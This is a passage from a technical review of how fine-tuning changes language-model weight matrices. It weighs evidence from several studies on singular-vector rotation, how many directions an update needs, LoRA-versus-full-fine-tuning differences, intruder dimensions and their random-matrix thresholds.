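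Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, studied continual pre-training, in which a finished base model trains on billions more tokens from a particular domain. They trained OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on domains such as mathematics and code. The singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed. When they put the base model's singular values back into the mathematics-trained matrices and kept the new singular vectors, accuracy on GSM8K stayed the same. They infer that the model adapts through changes in its singular vectors.

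This result rules out the possibility that training changed only the singular values, because restoring the old values would then have undone its effect. It is weaker evidence that the singular vectors rotated in any particular way, since nearly any small update changes the vectors much more than the values. For a small update ΔW, the i-th singular value changes by approximately uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ, and in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, these terms account for on average only 1/4,096 of a random update's squared norm.

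In *Diffract*, the vectors that changed most were at narrow peaks in the spectra of the attention heads, where many directions have about the same strength, and were not simply the leading ones. The updates also involved more than a few directions. Borodin and colleagues could remove the weakest 50% of the update's directions from the 7-billion-weight model, and 70% from the 13-billion one, without measurably reducing accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell sharply once they had removed more than 80% or 90%. The smallest model, after longer pre-training, lost about a tenth of its accuracy when they removed 30%.

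Selecting whole attention heads worked about as well as selecting directions. Borodin and colleagues could reset up to 60% of the heads to their base weights without a significant loss in performance. Resetting about 15% of them in the 7-billion-weight model raised its mathematics score by up to four points. Some of the changes from training were evidently unnecessary for the task, or slightly harmful to it.

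Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) connect the rotation of weight directions to lost generalisation in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*. They trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B on a card game that requires combining four numbers to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. To test generalisation, they changed these values to 11, 12 and 13. Llama's accuracy under the changed rule rose to 17.5% early in supervised fine-tuning and fell to 9.0% by the end. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 15.4%.

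As in *Diffract*, the singular values barely moved. When Jin and colleagues restored the base model's vectors for the top 20% of singular values, they recovered 70% to 80% of the performance under the changed rule. They also put the SFT model's vectors into the model trained with reinforcement learning. Llama's accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, but Qwen's only from 19.8% to 19.0%.

These experiments can't isolate rotation as the cause. Because the singular values hardly change, restoring all the old vectors nearly restores the old weights, and undoing a weight change should undo its effects. The samples are also small. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same lead author, lists 234 test problems for the game. On a test of that size, Qwen's fall from 19.7% to 17.1% during SFT is a difference of six problems, as is its later recovery.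 The follow-up describes the link between rotation and generalisation as a correlation, not a complete causal account.

It also includes a more informative intervention. During SFT, Jin and colleagues replaced each gradient G, the matrix that determines the next weight change, with

(I − UₖUₖᵀ) G (I − VₖVₖᵀ)

where Uₖ and Vₖ hold the k leading output and input directions. This removes every part of the change whose input or output lies along a protected direction. Accuracy under the changed rule was higher with protection at 9 of 12 checkpoints. At the last one it was 7.7% instead of 4.7%, while accuracy under the training rule was almost the same, at 75.7% instead of 76.1%.

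The higher accuracy under the changed rule is some evidence that disturbing the leading directions harms generalisation, although the last difference is only seven problems. The nearly equal accuracy under the training rule counts against the whole view, because it shows that the model could learn the card game about as well when its updates could not change the leading directions.

### When two strengths are nearly equal

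Both versions of the view rely on comparing singular vectors in the same position, and these comparisons can change when only the order of the vectors does. For example, adding 0.02 to the second entry of diag(5.00, 4.99) swaps the order of its two singular vectors, so the cosine similarity at each position falls from 1 to 0. Jin and colleagues give this sensitivity to order as a reason to compare subspaces instead.

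Comparing each vector with its best match anywhere in the new matrix solves the problem of order, but directions with nearly equal strengths can also mix. For example, adding 0.05 to both off-diagonal entries of diag(5.00, 4.99) changes the matrix by only 1% of its size, but it turns both directions by 42 degrees within their plane, so the best available match has a cosine of 0.74. If 16 such directions mix thoroughly, the best match can have a cosine as low as 0.25. Comparing whole subspaces avoids both problems, as long as the subspace's cutoff doesn't separate directions with nearly equal strengths.

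The contrast Yu and colleagues found between stable leading directions and less stable lower ones may be exaggerated, because reordering could explain part of the decline in cosines among the lower directions, where the strengths are closer together. Reordering can't explain the high cosines for the leading directions, since it can only lower a cosine that would otherwise have been high.

The problem probably affects *Diffract* more. Borodin and colleagues studied individual vectors by their best matches, which should be weaker at peaks in the spectrum, where many singular values are nearly equal. Vectors at the peaks could therefore seem to change most even if training treated every part of the spectrum alike. The researchers' averages for whole heads use index-matched cosines, so reordering can affect those too. But the problem can't explain the result of transplanting singular values,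 because that experiment measured accuracy and didn't depend on matching vectors.

Near ties are a less natural explanation for the LLaMA3-8B results, because they should disturb the crowded lower part of the spectrum first, and Si and colleagues found high similarity there. But amplification can also reorder the directions. If fine-tuning strengthens the tenth direction until it is the strongest, the first nine each move down one place, and all ten cosines fall to zero even though no direction has turned. The growth of the top singular values makes this plausible. A wholly new direction at the top fits the data less well, because it would push the old directions down and so lower the cosines far below the top as well.

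There is also a geometric reason to doubt that the top directions were new. The input directions of a full-rank square matrix are perpendicular and span the whole space, so if the lower ones had stayed exactly the same, the top ones could only have reordered or mixed among themselves. But this argument weakens quickly when the match is inexact. If about 4,000 lower directions each have a cosine of 0.99 with their old positions, their small rotations leave room for about 80 entirely new directions. Comparing the subspaces could settle the question, but Si and colleagues report only cosines between directions with the same index.

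Jin and colleagues compared subspaces for the card game, and their results support the version of this view in which the leading directions barely change. After SFT, the subspaces spanned by up to 384 leading input directions had turned by less than one degree from the base model's. At 512 directions the angle jumped to 14 degrees, perhaps because the cutoff fell among closely spaced singular values. Elsewhere they report that even the smallest angle in one key matrix was 25 to 30 degrees. The two results can't both be true of the same matrix, because a larger subspace would contain the nearly unchanged smaller ones, and its smallest angle would then be near zero.

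The matching problem mostly does not affect the restoration experiments, because they measure behaviour and replace vectors in large blocks. It can still cause errors at the edge of a block. In the example with 5.00 and 4.99, taking the first direction from the old matrix and the second from the new one would include the same direction twice and lose the other. This could add some noise, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 16.2% to 10.6%.

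### Adapters built on opposite bets

Developers have also designed adapters around these ideas. PiSSA splits the base matrix into its r leading components and the remainder, then freezes the remainder and trains the leading components as two thin matrices. MiLoRA instead trains the weakest components and freezes the rest. In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) argue for something closer to MiLoRA's approach, on the grounds that a new task can reuse the leading components, while the minor ones need substantial adaptation.

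The published scores don't consistently favour one bet:

| Method | Where training starts | GLUE average, from Yu and colleagues | Commonsense average, from Si and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Zero update | 88.62 | 82.8 |
| PiSSA | Leading directions | 89.83 | 75.4 |
| MiLoRA | Weakest directions | – | 81.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | Base weights | 88.25 | – |

PiSSA beats LoRA on GLUE with DeBERTa-v3-base but does much worse than LoRA on commonsense questions with LLaMA3-8B, even though it has twice as many trainable parameters in the second comparison. PiSSA also beats full fine-tuning on GLUE, although full fine-tuning could in principle reach every solution PiSSA can. So the scores must depend on how easily each method trains, and perhaps on how well it avoids overfitting, as well as on where the useful directions are.

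PiSSA's starting point also doesn't confine the update to the leading directions. In the first training step, each part of the change has its input or its output among those directions, but the other side can point anywhere. This restriction loosens as the thin matrices change during training. PiSSA's success is thus weaker evidence that fine-tuning works within the leading directions than it might seem from its design.

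Si and colleagues built an adapter, SpecLoRA, which adds to LoRA a set of learned factors intended to rescale the leading directions. In their tests, it averaged 89.48 on GLUE, compared with 88.13 for ordinary LoRA. But a variant aimed at the weakest directions scored 89.09, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing the leading ones. Also, to avoid computing an SVD, SpecLoRA multiplies the raw entries in the first k rows and columns of the weight matrix. These entries have no special connection to the leading singular directions, so SpecLoRA's score is weak evidence about them.

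As with SMoA, even a properly confined adapter can only show that a restricted update is enough for the task, not that unrestricted training would produce one. To count as evidence for leading directions, the adapter should at least outperform adapters of the same size confined to other directions. Yu and colleagues made that comparison and found modest differences.

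## The view that fine-tuning spreads its effect over many directions

A third view is that fine-tuning changes most directions of each weight matrix a little, and that the new behaviour depends on many of these directions together. On this view, no small group of directions accounts for what fine-tuning does, whether those directions are strong or weak in the base model.

### What each token adds to a matrix

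To adjust a layer that computes Wx, training needs the gradient, a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the loss (the error that training tries to reduce). For one token t, it is

Gₜ = δₜxₜᵀ

Here xₜ is the activation vector entering the layer, and δₜ is the output error, which measures how the loss would change if each of the layer's outputs rose slightly. *AlphaToken* (2026), a paper on choosing which tokens to train on, treats the rank-one form of this product as an elementary fact. One step of plain gradient descent on a single token would therefore produce a perfectly concentrated update, with xₜ as its input direction and δₜ as its output direction.

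*Backward Lens* (2024) proves that the sum produced by a batch of N tokens, δ₁x₁ᵀ + … + δ_Nx_Nᵀ, has rank at most N. This limit hardly matters in practice. Each training step in Altaf's experiments summed up to 8,192 rank-one terms (16 sequences of up to 512 tokens), while the matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B have at most 896 directions. The SFT run took 1,840 such steps.

The sum stays low-rank only if the tokens have something in common. If two tokens have the same input x, their terms combine into one:

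δ₁xᵀ + δ₂xᵀ = (δ₁ + δ₂)xᵀ

The same happens if they have the same error. *Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024) explains the general rule that the rank of the gradient can't exceed the number of independent directions among the inputs or among the errors, whichever is smaller.

Training on a single fact comes close to this case, because the same few inputs and errors recur at every step. In *Behemoth*, when a small model was fully fine-tuned to change one fact, fewer than 40 of 256 directions captured 95% of the change in its weights. Ordinary text is much more varied. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measures the errors at the output of Pythia-1B, a small open language model. Fewer than 1,000 components reproduce 70% of them, but 99.9% takes up to 30,000 for a batch of 500,000 tokens.

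Most real batches are probably between these extremes, and even a small shared part has a large effect on the sum. Suppose each token's term is the sum of a shared rank-one matrix of size 0.01 and an unrelated random matrix of size 1. Over 10,000 tokens, the shared parts add up to a size of 100. The random parts mostly cancel, so their total size is also about 100, spread over many directions. The shared direction then has about half the energy, although it is a tiny part of each token's term. This would produce the shape that Altaf measured, with a few strong directions and a long tail.

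It also means that a leading direction may reflect what the training texts have in common, regardless of what the model learns from them. Altaf tested something close to this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. In a control run, Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs. The model from the real run preferred the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs, while the control stayed at chance. Yet the 16 leading output directions of the two updates had an overlap of 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two real runs with different random seeds. Unrelated subspaces would have an overlap of 0.02 to 0.04. The preferences therefore seem to have had little influence on the leading directions, although the real and control runs shared the pairs that Altaf left unswapped.

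The optimizer can add more directions. Most developers use a version of Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by a measure of that entry's recent size, so its first step depends on little more than the signs of the entries. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 gradient with i − j + ½ in row i, column j has rank 2, but the matrix of its signs has rank 1,000. Even so, 81% of the sign matrix's energy is in its top two directions, so having many directions doesn't guarantee an even spread.

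### How many directions an update needs

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) report the best-known measurement in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, then examined the weight updates from full fine-tuning on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. In a query matrix with 4,096 directions, about 2,000 were needed to capture 90% of the update's energy. Most LoRA papers use a rank between 8 and 64. The number of directions needed to capture 90% of the energy was already 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks after the first 250 million tokens, and it rose with further training. It was higher in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices.

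These figures made it hard to maintain that full fine-tuning finds low-rank updates by itself. But they are weak evidence that the learning was spread out, because noise gives almost the same result. The strongest 51% of directions in a square noise matrix, or about 2,090 out of 4,096, hold 90% of its energy by the Marchenko–Pastur law. Biderman and colleagues themselves found that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix produced similar spectra. They also point out that reconstructing an update may take more directions than performing the task does, and that they analysed only continued pre-training, not fine-tuning on instructions.

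Accuracy scores are more direct evidence that some training needs many directions. After full fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of code, a model solved 26.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. The best LoRA model, with r = 256, solved 22.4%, about what the fully fine-tuned model had reached after 4 billion tokens. On a much smaller set of programming instructions, LoRA with r = 256 matched full fine-tuning, at just under 50%, while LoRA models with smaller r did worse.

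However, training an adapter differs from compressing a finished update, and a truncation test can distinguish the two. In *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on three tasks. They then kept only the 128 leading directions of the update to each of 196 matrices.

| Task | Energy outside the top 128 directions (median) | Points lost | Share of the gain lost |
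|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual facts | 45% | 4.92 | 8.5% |
| Medical questions | 64% | 1.41 | 14.1% |
| Database queries | 60% | 1.70 | 14.7% |

Discarding around half of the updates' energy removed only about a tenth of the improvement. Their energy was much more spread out than their effect, which is evidence against a strong version of the spread view. The concentration of energy was also a poor predictor of which task would lose the most from truncation. The update for counterfactual facts was the most concentrated of the three, but truncating it lowered the score by the most points. Tang and colleagues tested one trained model per task, so the ranking of the tasks could change with another run.

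Other truncation tests suggest that much of the tail can be removed, but usually not all of it. Borodin and colleagues could remove half or more of the directions from the updates of their larger models. Longer pre-training didn't reliably make the updates of their smallest model easier to compress, so model size mattered more. For RLVR, some researchers report that a single direction per matrix recovers most of the gain.

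Truncation tests are also hard to interpret because removing directions makes the update smaller, which can itself raise accuracy. In Altaf's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, removing the weakest 17% or so of the update's directions, which held 1.1% of its energy, had no measurable effect on GSM8K accuracy. Removing directions that held 59% of the energy lowered accuracy by about four points. But shrinking the whole update by about a quarter, without selecting any directions, raised accuracy from 62.3% to 65.8%. Halving only the tail shrank the update by the same amount but raised accuracy by just 0.6 points, a difference that could be chance. An unchanged score after truncation can therefore combine a loss from the missing directions with a gain from the smaller size. Comparing a truncated update with a uniformly scaled one of the same size can check for this.

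### Removing the weakest directions of the whole matrix

Staats and colleagues ran their removal experiment on the singular directions of the whole weight matrix W, not those of the update. They divided the singular values of BERT's matrices into ten groups by strength and removed one group at a time, either before or after fine-tuning the model on BoolQ. Removing the weakest tenth before fine-tuning left the fine-tuned model's accuracy within the normal variation between five training runs, but removing it afterward sharply reduced accuracy. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the weak directions.

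The paper uses this result to explain a conflict in earlier research. Researchers who fine-tuned a model before removing its small singular values found that those values were essential, while others who did no further fine-tuning found that removing them could improve performance.

The comparison is confounded, though, because fine-tuning can repair the damage from removing directions beforehand but not from removing them afterwards. The difference in accuracy could therefore appear even if the weak directions were equally important at both times. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that weak directions matter even before fine-tuning. In Pythia without task-specific fine-tuning, removing the weakest tenth of directions from some feed-forward matrices harmed text prediction more than removing groups from the middle of the spectrum.

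The strong directions also remained important. Removing the strongest tenth after fine-tuning reduced BERT almost to random guessing. The experiment therefore fits a broad effect better than one confined to the tail. Jin and colleagues likewise found that singular-value changes in their card-game models weren't concentrated at either end of the spectrum, although singular values are an insensitive measure of small updates.

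Removing directions from a layer can also lower a model's accuracy when the layer was never trained. Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier while keeping its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. When they removed singular values making up 80% of the total from those two layers, the classifier's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. A similar classifier whose first layers had been trained fell from 53.5% to about 50%. The frozen layers contained only noise, but the later layers had learned to rely on those particular random values. A fall in accuracy therefore shows that the model depends on a direction, but not that the direction stores something the model learned. Liu and colleagues cite the removal results for language models as a reason not to treat the weak directions of pretrained matrices as noise, but those results alone can't settle whether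 the directions are noise.

### Compressible updates and different routes

An update can lose some of its effect when truncated, even if a few directions hold much of its energy. Kazakov, Javat and Cakir (2026), in *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?*, fine-tuned SAM-3, a model that outlines objects in images, on medical scans, aerial pictures and photographs of materials. In the attention matrices they examined, a few directions held a large share of the full fine-tuning update's energy. They then replaced the attention updates for colon scans with low-rank versions. Performance improved as they kept more directions but stayed below that of the fully fine-tuned model.

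This may be evidence for a useful tail, but full fine-tuning also changed weights outside these attention matrices. If the reconstruction omitted those changes, some of the shortfall would remain no matter how many attention directions it included. The experiment doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from each cause.

LoRA with r = 8 slightly outperformed full fine-tuning on the colon scans, but the two methods mostly changed different parts of the model. On an overlap score where 1 means that the predicted outline matches the true one exactly, LoRA scored 0.865, full fine-tuning 0.860, and the base model 0.790. Within the attention matrices, 95% of the energy of the full update was in the part that draws the final outline, while 98% of the energy of LoRA's update was in the part that processes the image. QuanTA, another compact adapter, showed nearly the same pattern as LoRA.

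LoRA therefore can't have succeeded by approximating the full update. There seem to be several good solutions, and the number of directions a solution uses is not a fixed property of the task. However, the training settings may partly explain where the changes occurred. Kazakov and colleagues trained the adapters at a single learning rate, but in full fine-tuning they used lower rates for the pretrained image and text encoders where applicable. The lower rates alone would have reduced the image-processing part's share of the change.

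### A low-dimensional path through full-rank matrices

The largest gap between energy and effect appears in much smaller models. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. Each model learned to compute x + y, x × y and x² + y² from half of the 9,409 possible pairs of x and y, and Xu tested it on the other half. The three tasks shared a trunk of attention and feed-forward layers but had separate output layers.

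Xu used three model sizes, from 315,000 to 2.2 million weights, and five strengths of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In all 15 conditions, the models eventually "grokked", meaning they abruptly began to solve new pairs long after memorising the training pairs, and mean test accuracy exceeded 97%.

Xu then tried to rebuild the trained trunk in three ways, keeping the trained output layers and token embeddings. For the first, Xu saved the model at many points during training, wrote all the weights at each point as one long list, subtracted the starting weights and found the main directions in which the list had moved. The second was the usual truncation test on the total change in each matrix. For the third, Xu wrote the total change in each matrix as one row of a combined table and truncated the SVD of that table, which can capture patterns that several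 matrices share.

| What Xu kept of the change | Mean accuracy across the 15 conditions |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98–100% |
| 3 directions of the path | 57–99% |
| 5 directions of the path | 93–99% |
| 64 singular directions of each matrix | 3–87% |
| Half of the singular directions of the combined table | 1–11% |

Three to five directions of the path were usually enough to bring every task above 95% of its original accuracy, though the number ranged from two to six. By contrast, keeping 50 singular directions of each matrix preserved about 88% of the energy but left accuracy near chance (about 1%). Accuracy began to recover only with around 80 to 100 directions. The paper reports inconsistent results for 64 directions. Its summary gives a mean accuracy of about 1%, but the values in its results table range from 3% to 87%, with the lowest under the strongest weight decay.

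The path and the matrices can differ so much because a direction of the path, like each adjustment in the random subspaces of Aghajanyan and colleagues, changes every matrix at once and can have full rank in each of them. Suppose training simply adds a growing multiple of the identity matrix I:

W(t) = W₀ + tI

Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by tI, where I is the identity matrix and t grows during training. The path is a straight line, so one direction describes it exactly. But the update has full rank and equal singular values, so keeping half of its singular directions would lose half of its energy (the sum of its squared singular values). An update can also have rank one while its path spans several directions. If training adds 1 to the first diagonal entry, then moves that 1 to the second entry, then to the third, the update has rank one after each step, but the path turns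 in a new direction each time.

A low-dimensional path also doesn't make the result simple to describe. Xu suggests that the starting weights and a few path directions would be a compact representation of the model. But each path direction contains one number for every weight it covers, so storing five takes five times as much space as storing the final update. A single direction would suffice for any model if it pointed straight from the starting weights to the final ones, so the finding that a few directions are enough mainly shows how straight the path was.

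Independent evidence shows that such paths are unusually straight. In Xu's companion paper *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), one direction accounts for 68% to 83% of the variance in the path of the attention weights, at least five standard deviations above the share expected from a random walk. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) reports an almost one-dimensional path for a transformer trained partly on language modelling. This paper measures movement from the starting point instead of from the average checkpoint, so a steady drift counts as a direction.

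Weight decay could produce both of Xu's main results without any learned information in the weak singular directions. Xu's models started from random weights, and in the largest model under the strongest decay, which generalised within 6,400 steps, decay alone would have shrunk those weights to less than 0.2% of their original size. The total change in each matrix would include the removal of these random starting values. This removal adds only one direction to the training path, because all the starting weights shrink in proportion, but the change it makes to each matrix has full rank.

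Truncating the change would then leave part of the random starting matrix in place, which could obscure what the model had learned. This might also explain why truncation did more damage under stronger decay, if the final weights were smaller and so easier to obscure. Xu truncated only the changes, and truncating the final matrices would help test this explanation. Decay is probably not the whole explanation, since the companion paper also found fairly straight paths in models trained without it.

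Xu trained these models from scratch, so the results don't apply directly to fine-tuning, which starts from weights that already work and doesn't have to erase them. The truncation tests by Tang and colleagues are more relevant to fine-tuned language models. In those tests, 128 directions per matrix kept at least 85% of the gain.

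## Whether low-rank adapters create the concentration found in them

Much of the evidence for strong concentration comes from LoRA, whose updates have at most r directions. But trained adapters are often much more concentrated than this limit requires. This may be because the tasks need only a few directions, or because LoRA training favours a few directions whatever the task.

### Concentration below the rank limit

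Lion, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PoLAR*, trained LoRA adapters with r = 32 on Llama-2-7B. The update to one weight matrix had a stable rank of 1.06, so a single direction held 94% of its energy. They then wrote the update as XΘYᵀ, where X and Y each have perpendicular columns of unit length and the small matrix Θ sets the strengths. With the same r, the stable rank for the same weight matrix rose to 5.49. They also changed the optimizer, so the new form may not account for the whole increase.

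Multiplying two matrices can increase concentration. Suppose A and B each have singular values of 3 and 1, and their directions line up. The top direction has 90% of the energy in each factor, but the product has singular values of 9 and 1, so its top direction has 98.8%. Training can increase concentration further because, under plain gradient descent, the gradient for A contains a factor of Bᵀ and the gradient for B contains a factor of Aᵀ, so a direction that is strong in one matrix grows faster in the other.

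Sawada and Goyal removed the rank limit by setting r = 896, the highest rank their feed-forward matrices could have. On Hausa instructions, LoRA's update still had an effective rank of only 341, compared with 806 when they trained the same matrices directly. PiSSA uses the same product form as LoRA but starts from the base matrix's own singular directions instead of from zero. Its update reached an effective rank of 829 on GSM8K, close to the 839 of direct training. The product form therefore can't fully explain LoRA's lower rank, and LoRA's starting point probably matters too.

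The optimizer also affects how concentrated the changes are. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature*, trained adapters with r = 128 on GPT-2 Small. A single step could change the weights along up to 256 directions, because each step changes both of the adapter's thin matrices. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, a few directions dominated each step. Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each step more equal, spread the change over many more. They measured only single steps, and the finished update could be more or less concentrated than those steps.

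### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked at the fine-tuned matrix W itself. They call one of its singular vectors an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base matrix is below a threshold ε. They count intruders as follows:

1. Compute the SVD of W₀ and of W.
2. Take the k strongest output directions of W, usually with k = 10.
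3. Find each one's highest cosine with any output direction of W₀.
4. Count it as an intruder if that cosine is below ε, and add up the counts over all the model's matrices.

A vector can be unlike every one of a set of perpendicular vectors that span the space, because it can have a small component along each of them. In 4,096 dimensions, its highest cosine with any of them can be as low as 1/√4,096, or about 0.016.

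The procedure searches all the base directions, so reordering them can't create an intruder, and at least five directions of nearly equal strength would have to mix to bring the highest cosine below 0.5.

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks. They also examined LLaMA-7B models trained to follow instructions, and the LLaMA2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. LoRA produced intruders in RoBERTa for r up to 16 and in LLaMA2-7B for r up to at least 256, but one LLaMA2-7B adapter with r = 2,048 had none. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had an intruder among their ten strongest directions, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. Four LoRA variants, including PiSSA, also produced intruders. *VeFA* (2025) independently reports intruders in LoRA models based on RoBERTa-large.

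The contrast is weaker outside the ten strongest directions. Across whole matrices, with ε = 0.5, LoRA and full fine-tuning produced similar numbers of intruders in the LLaMA2-7B models trained on programming instructions. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute this to the large shift from ordinary language to code. Sawada and Goyal used a stricter test, counting a match only when the cosine was at least 0.9. Unmatched directions accounted for 96% of the sum of W's singular values after LoRA and 94% after direct training. Mixing among directions of similar strength could explain much of this, since an equal mix of two original directions would fail the test.

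Shuttleworth and colleagues also tested the effect of the product form by giving A equal singular values, freezing it and training only B. The number of strong intruders fell sharply, even though the rank limit was the same.

### How strong a new direction must be

A random matrix gives a simple case in which we can calculate when an intruder appears. Let W₀ be a large n by n matrix whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/n. Its bulk of singular values ends at 2. Now add θuvᵀ, one direction of strength θ with u and v chosen at random. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved what happens as n grows. If θ is greater than 1, then

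top singular value = θ + 1/θ

squared overlap = 1 − 1/θ²

where the overlap is the cosine between the new top direction and the added one. If θ is 1 or less, the top singular value stays at 2 and the overlap is zero.

| Strength added | Top singular value | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 |

An added direction of strength 2 therefore produces an outlier at 2.5. The new top direction lies mostly along the added one and has only a tiny component along each old direction, so it is an intruder. The update has an energy of 4, which is only about 0.1% of the energy of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of this kind (about 4,096).

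If an update spreads the same energy over 100 random directions, each has energy 0.04 and strength 0.2, far below the threshold of 1, so no outlier appears. The update would need more than 25 times as much energy to push all 100 directions past the threshold.

Shuttleworth and colleagues had suggested a rougher condition, that a random direction becomes an intruder if it is stronger than the base matrix's largest singular value. For this random matrix, the true threshold is half that value. The theorem assumes that the update has a small, fixed number of directions and that these are independent of the base matrix. The second assumption matters because adding strength 2 along the base matrix's own top direction would give a singular value of 4 and no intruder.

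### Thresholds in trained models

Pretrained weights have a different spectrum from noise, so their thresholds differ too. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate a critical strength for each matrix from its singular values before fine-tuning. For a square matrix with n singular values, it is

critical strength = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) = (1/n) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z is slightly larger than the top singular value σ₁. For the random matrix above, this gives 1. Dividing the critical strength by the strength of the trained adapter's leading direction gives s*, the factor by which one would have to multiply the adapter to produce an intruder. If s* is below 1, the adapter should already have produced one.

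They tested this on 18 adapters for seven base models. For each adapted matrix, they multiplied the update by 25 different factors and recorded the first factor at which an intruder appeared among the ten strongest directions, with ε = 0.5. The prediction was between half and twice the measured value in 82.2% of the 9,840 matrices.

The share of matrices with intruders varied widely between base models, even with the same r and training recipe. At r = 256, without extra scaling, it was 0% in OLMo-2, 8% to 17% in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, 45% in Mamba, which has no attention layers, and 91% in Mistral. The number of intruders therefore depends heavily on the base model's spectrum, as well as on LoRA and the task.

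Using each adapter's median measured threshold for all of its matrices would be right 83% of the time, about as often as the 82.2% achieved here, although this requires measuring the thresholds first. The rougher condition from Shuttleworth and colleagues was right for 71% of matrices, but it ranked them slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.66 for Xie and Alanwar's condition. Xie and Alanwar had set a minimum of 0.60 for this correlation, and the lower end of their confidence interval was 0.58. Intruders also tended to appear at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted.

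The better evidence for the formula is that it predicted which matrices would have intruders in the adapters as trained. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it would rank them correctly about 89% of the time.

The results also depend on the value of z chosen as the edge of the spectrum. At z = σ₁, one term of the sum becomes infinite and the critical strength falls to zero, so z has to be slightly higher. Moving z from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ typically changed the result by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of the models and 3.4 to 4.3 in the other two. These changes exceed the factor of two within which a prediction counts as correct.

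It is also unclear whether a few isolated large singular values should define the edge. When Xie and Alanwar ignored them, the average rank correlation rose to 0.90, but the predicted thresholds were typically too low by a factor of 1.5. The geometric mean of the estimates with and without these values was within a factor of two for 98% of matrices. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing their results, but it also worked for 99.7% of the matrices in six adapters from other developers.

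### The role of the learning rate

Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with the same data and number of steps. The updates had participation ratios of about 385 in Qwen and 345 in Llama, and intruders appeared in only 0.5% of Qwen's matrices and none of Llama's. Outside the base matrix's leading directions, the strongest part of the update typically had only 0.5% of the critical strength in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama. They say these results differ from LoRA's because full fine-tuning spreads the update over many directions, while LoRA puts comparable energy into far fewer.

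Their own figures suggest that the full updates were also much smaller. An update with a participation ratio of 385 has at least 1/385 of its energy in its top direction. Strength is the square root of energy, so the top direction has at least about one twentieth of the strength the update would have if all its energy were in one direction. Concentrated that way, Qwen's update would have reached at most about 20 × 0.5% = 10%, far below the threshold. The same calculation gives about 15% for Llama. These figures would be too low if the updates' strongest directions were mostly among the base matrix's leading directions, which the measurement leaves out.

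The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, has a large effect on the size of an update. Xie and Alanwar trained Mistral adapters on mathematics with r = 256 and six learning rates:

| Learning rate | Matrices with intruders |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 27% |
| 0.0002 | 91% |
| 0.0004 | 93% |
| 0.0008 | 100% |

All six adapters have the same form and rank limit, so LoRA doesn't inevitably produce intruders. Mistral also didn't need most of its intruders to learn the task. Halving the learning rate to 0.0001 removed more than two thirds of them, while accuracy on 500 GSM8K problems went from 64.6% to 68.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

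The learning rate may also explain why two results about rank appear to conflict. In Mistral, at a fixed learning rate, the share of matrices with intruders rose from 49% at r = 8 to 91% at r = 256. In RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer intruders at high r, but they lowered the learning rate in proportion as they raised r, from 0.0012 at r = 1 to about 0.00002 at r = 64. The lower learning rate, rather than the higher rank, could therefore have caused the decline.

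Their full fine-tuning runs used a rate of 0.00001, lower than all of these. Using the same rate for both methods wouldn't make the comparison fair, since a step in A or B has a different effect from a step in W. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that the best learning rates differ even among LoRA variants. A better comparison would match task performance and the size of the updates. Shuttleworth and colleagues matched RoBERTa's performance closely, but not the size of its updates.

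Xie and Alanwar did match sizes in an experiment with artificial updates to about 24 Qwen matrices. They gave all the updates to a matrix the same energy but varied the number of directions and their positions:

| Artificial update | Result |
|---|---|
| One random direction | Intruders in every matrix, at the predicted strength |
| 16 random directions | Intruders at about three times that strength |
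| One or many of the base matrix's leading directions | No intruders at any strength |
| One of the base matrix's weaker directions | A new outlier, but no intruder |

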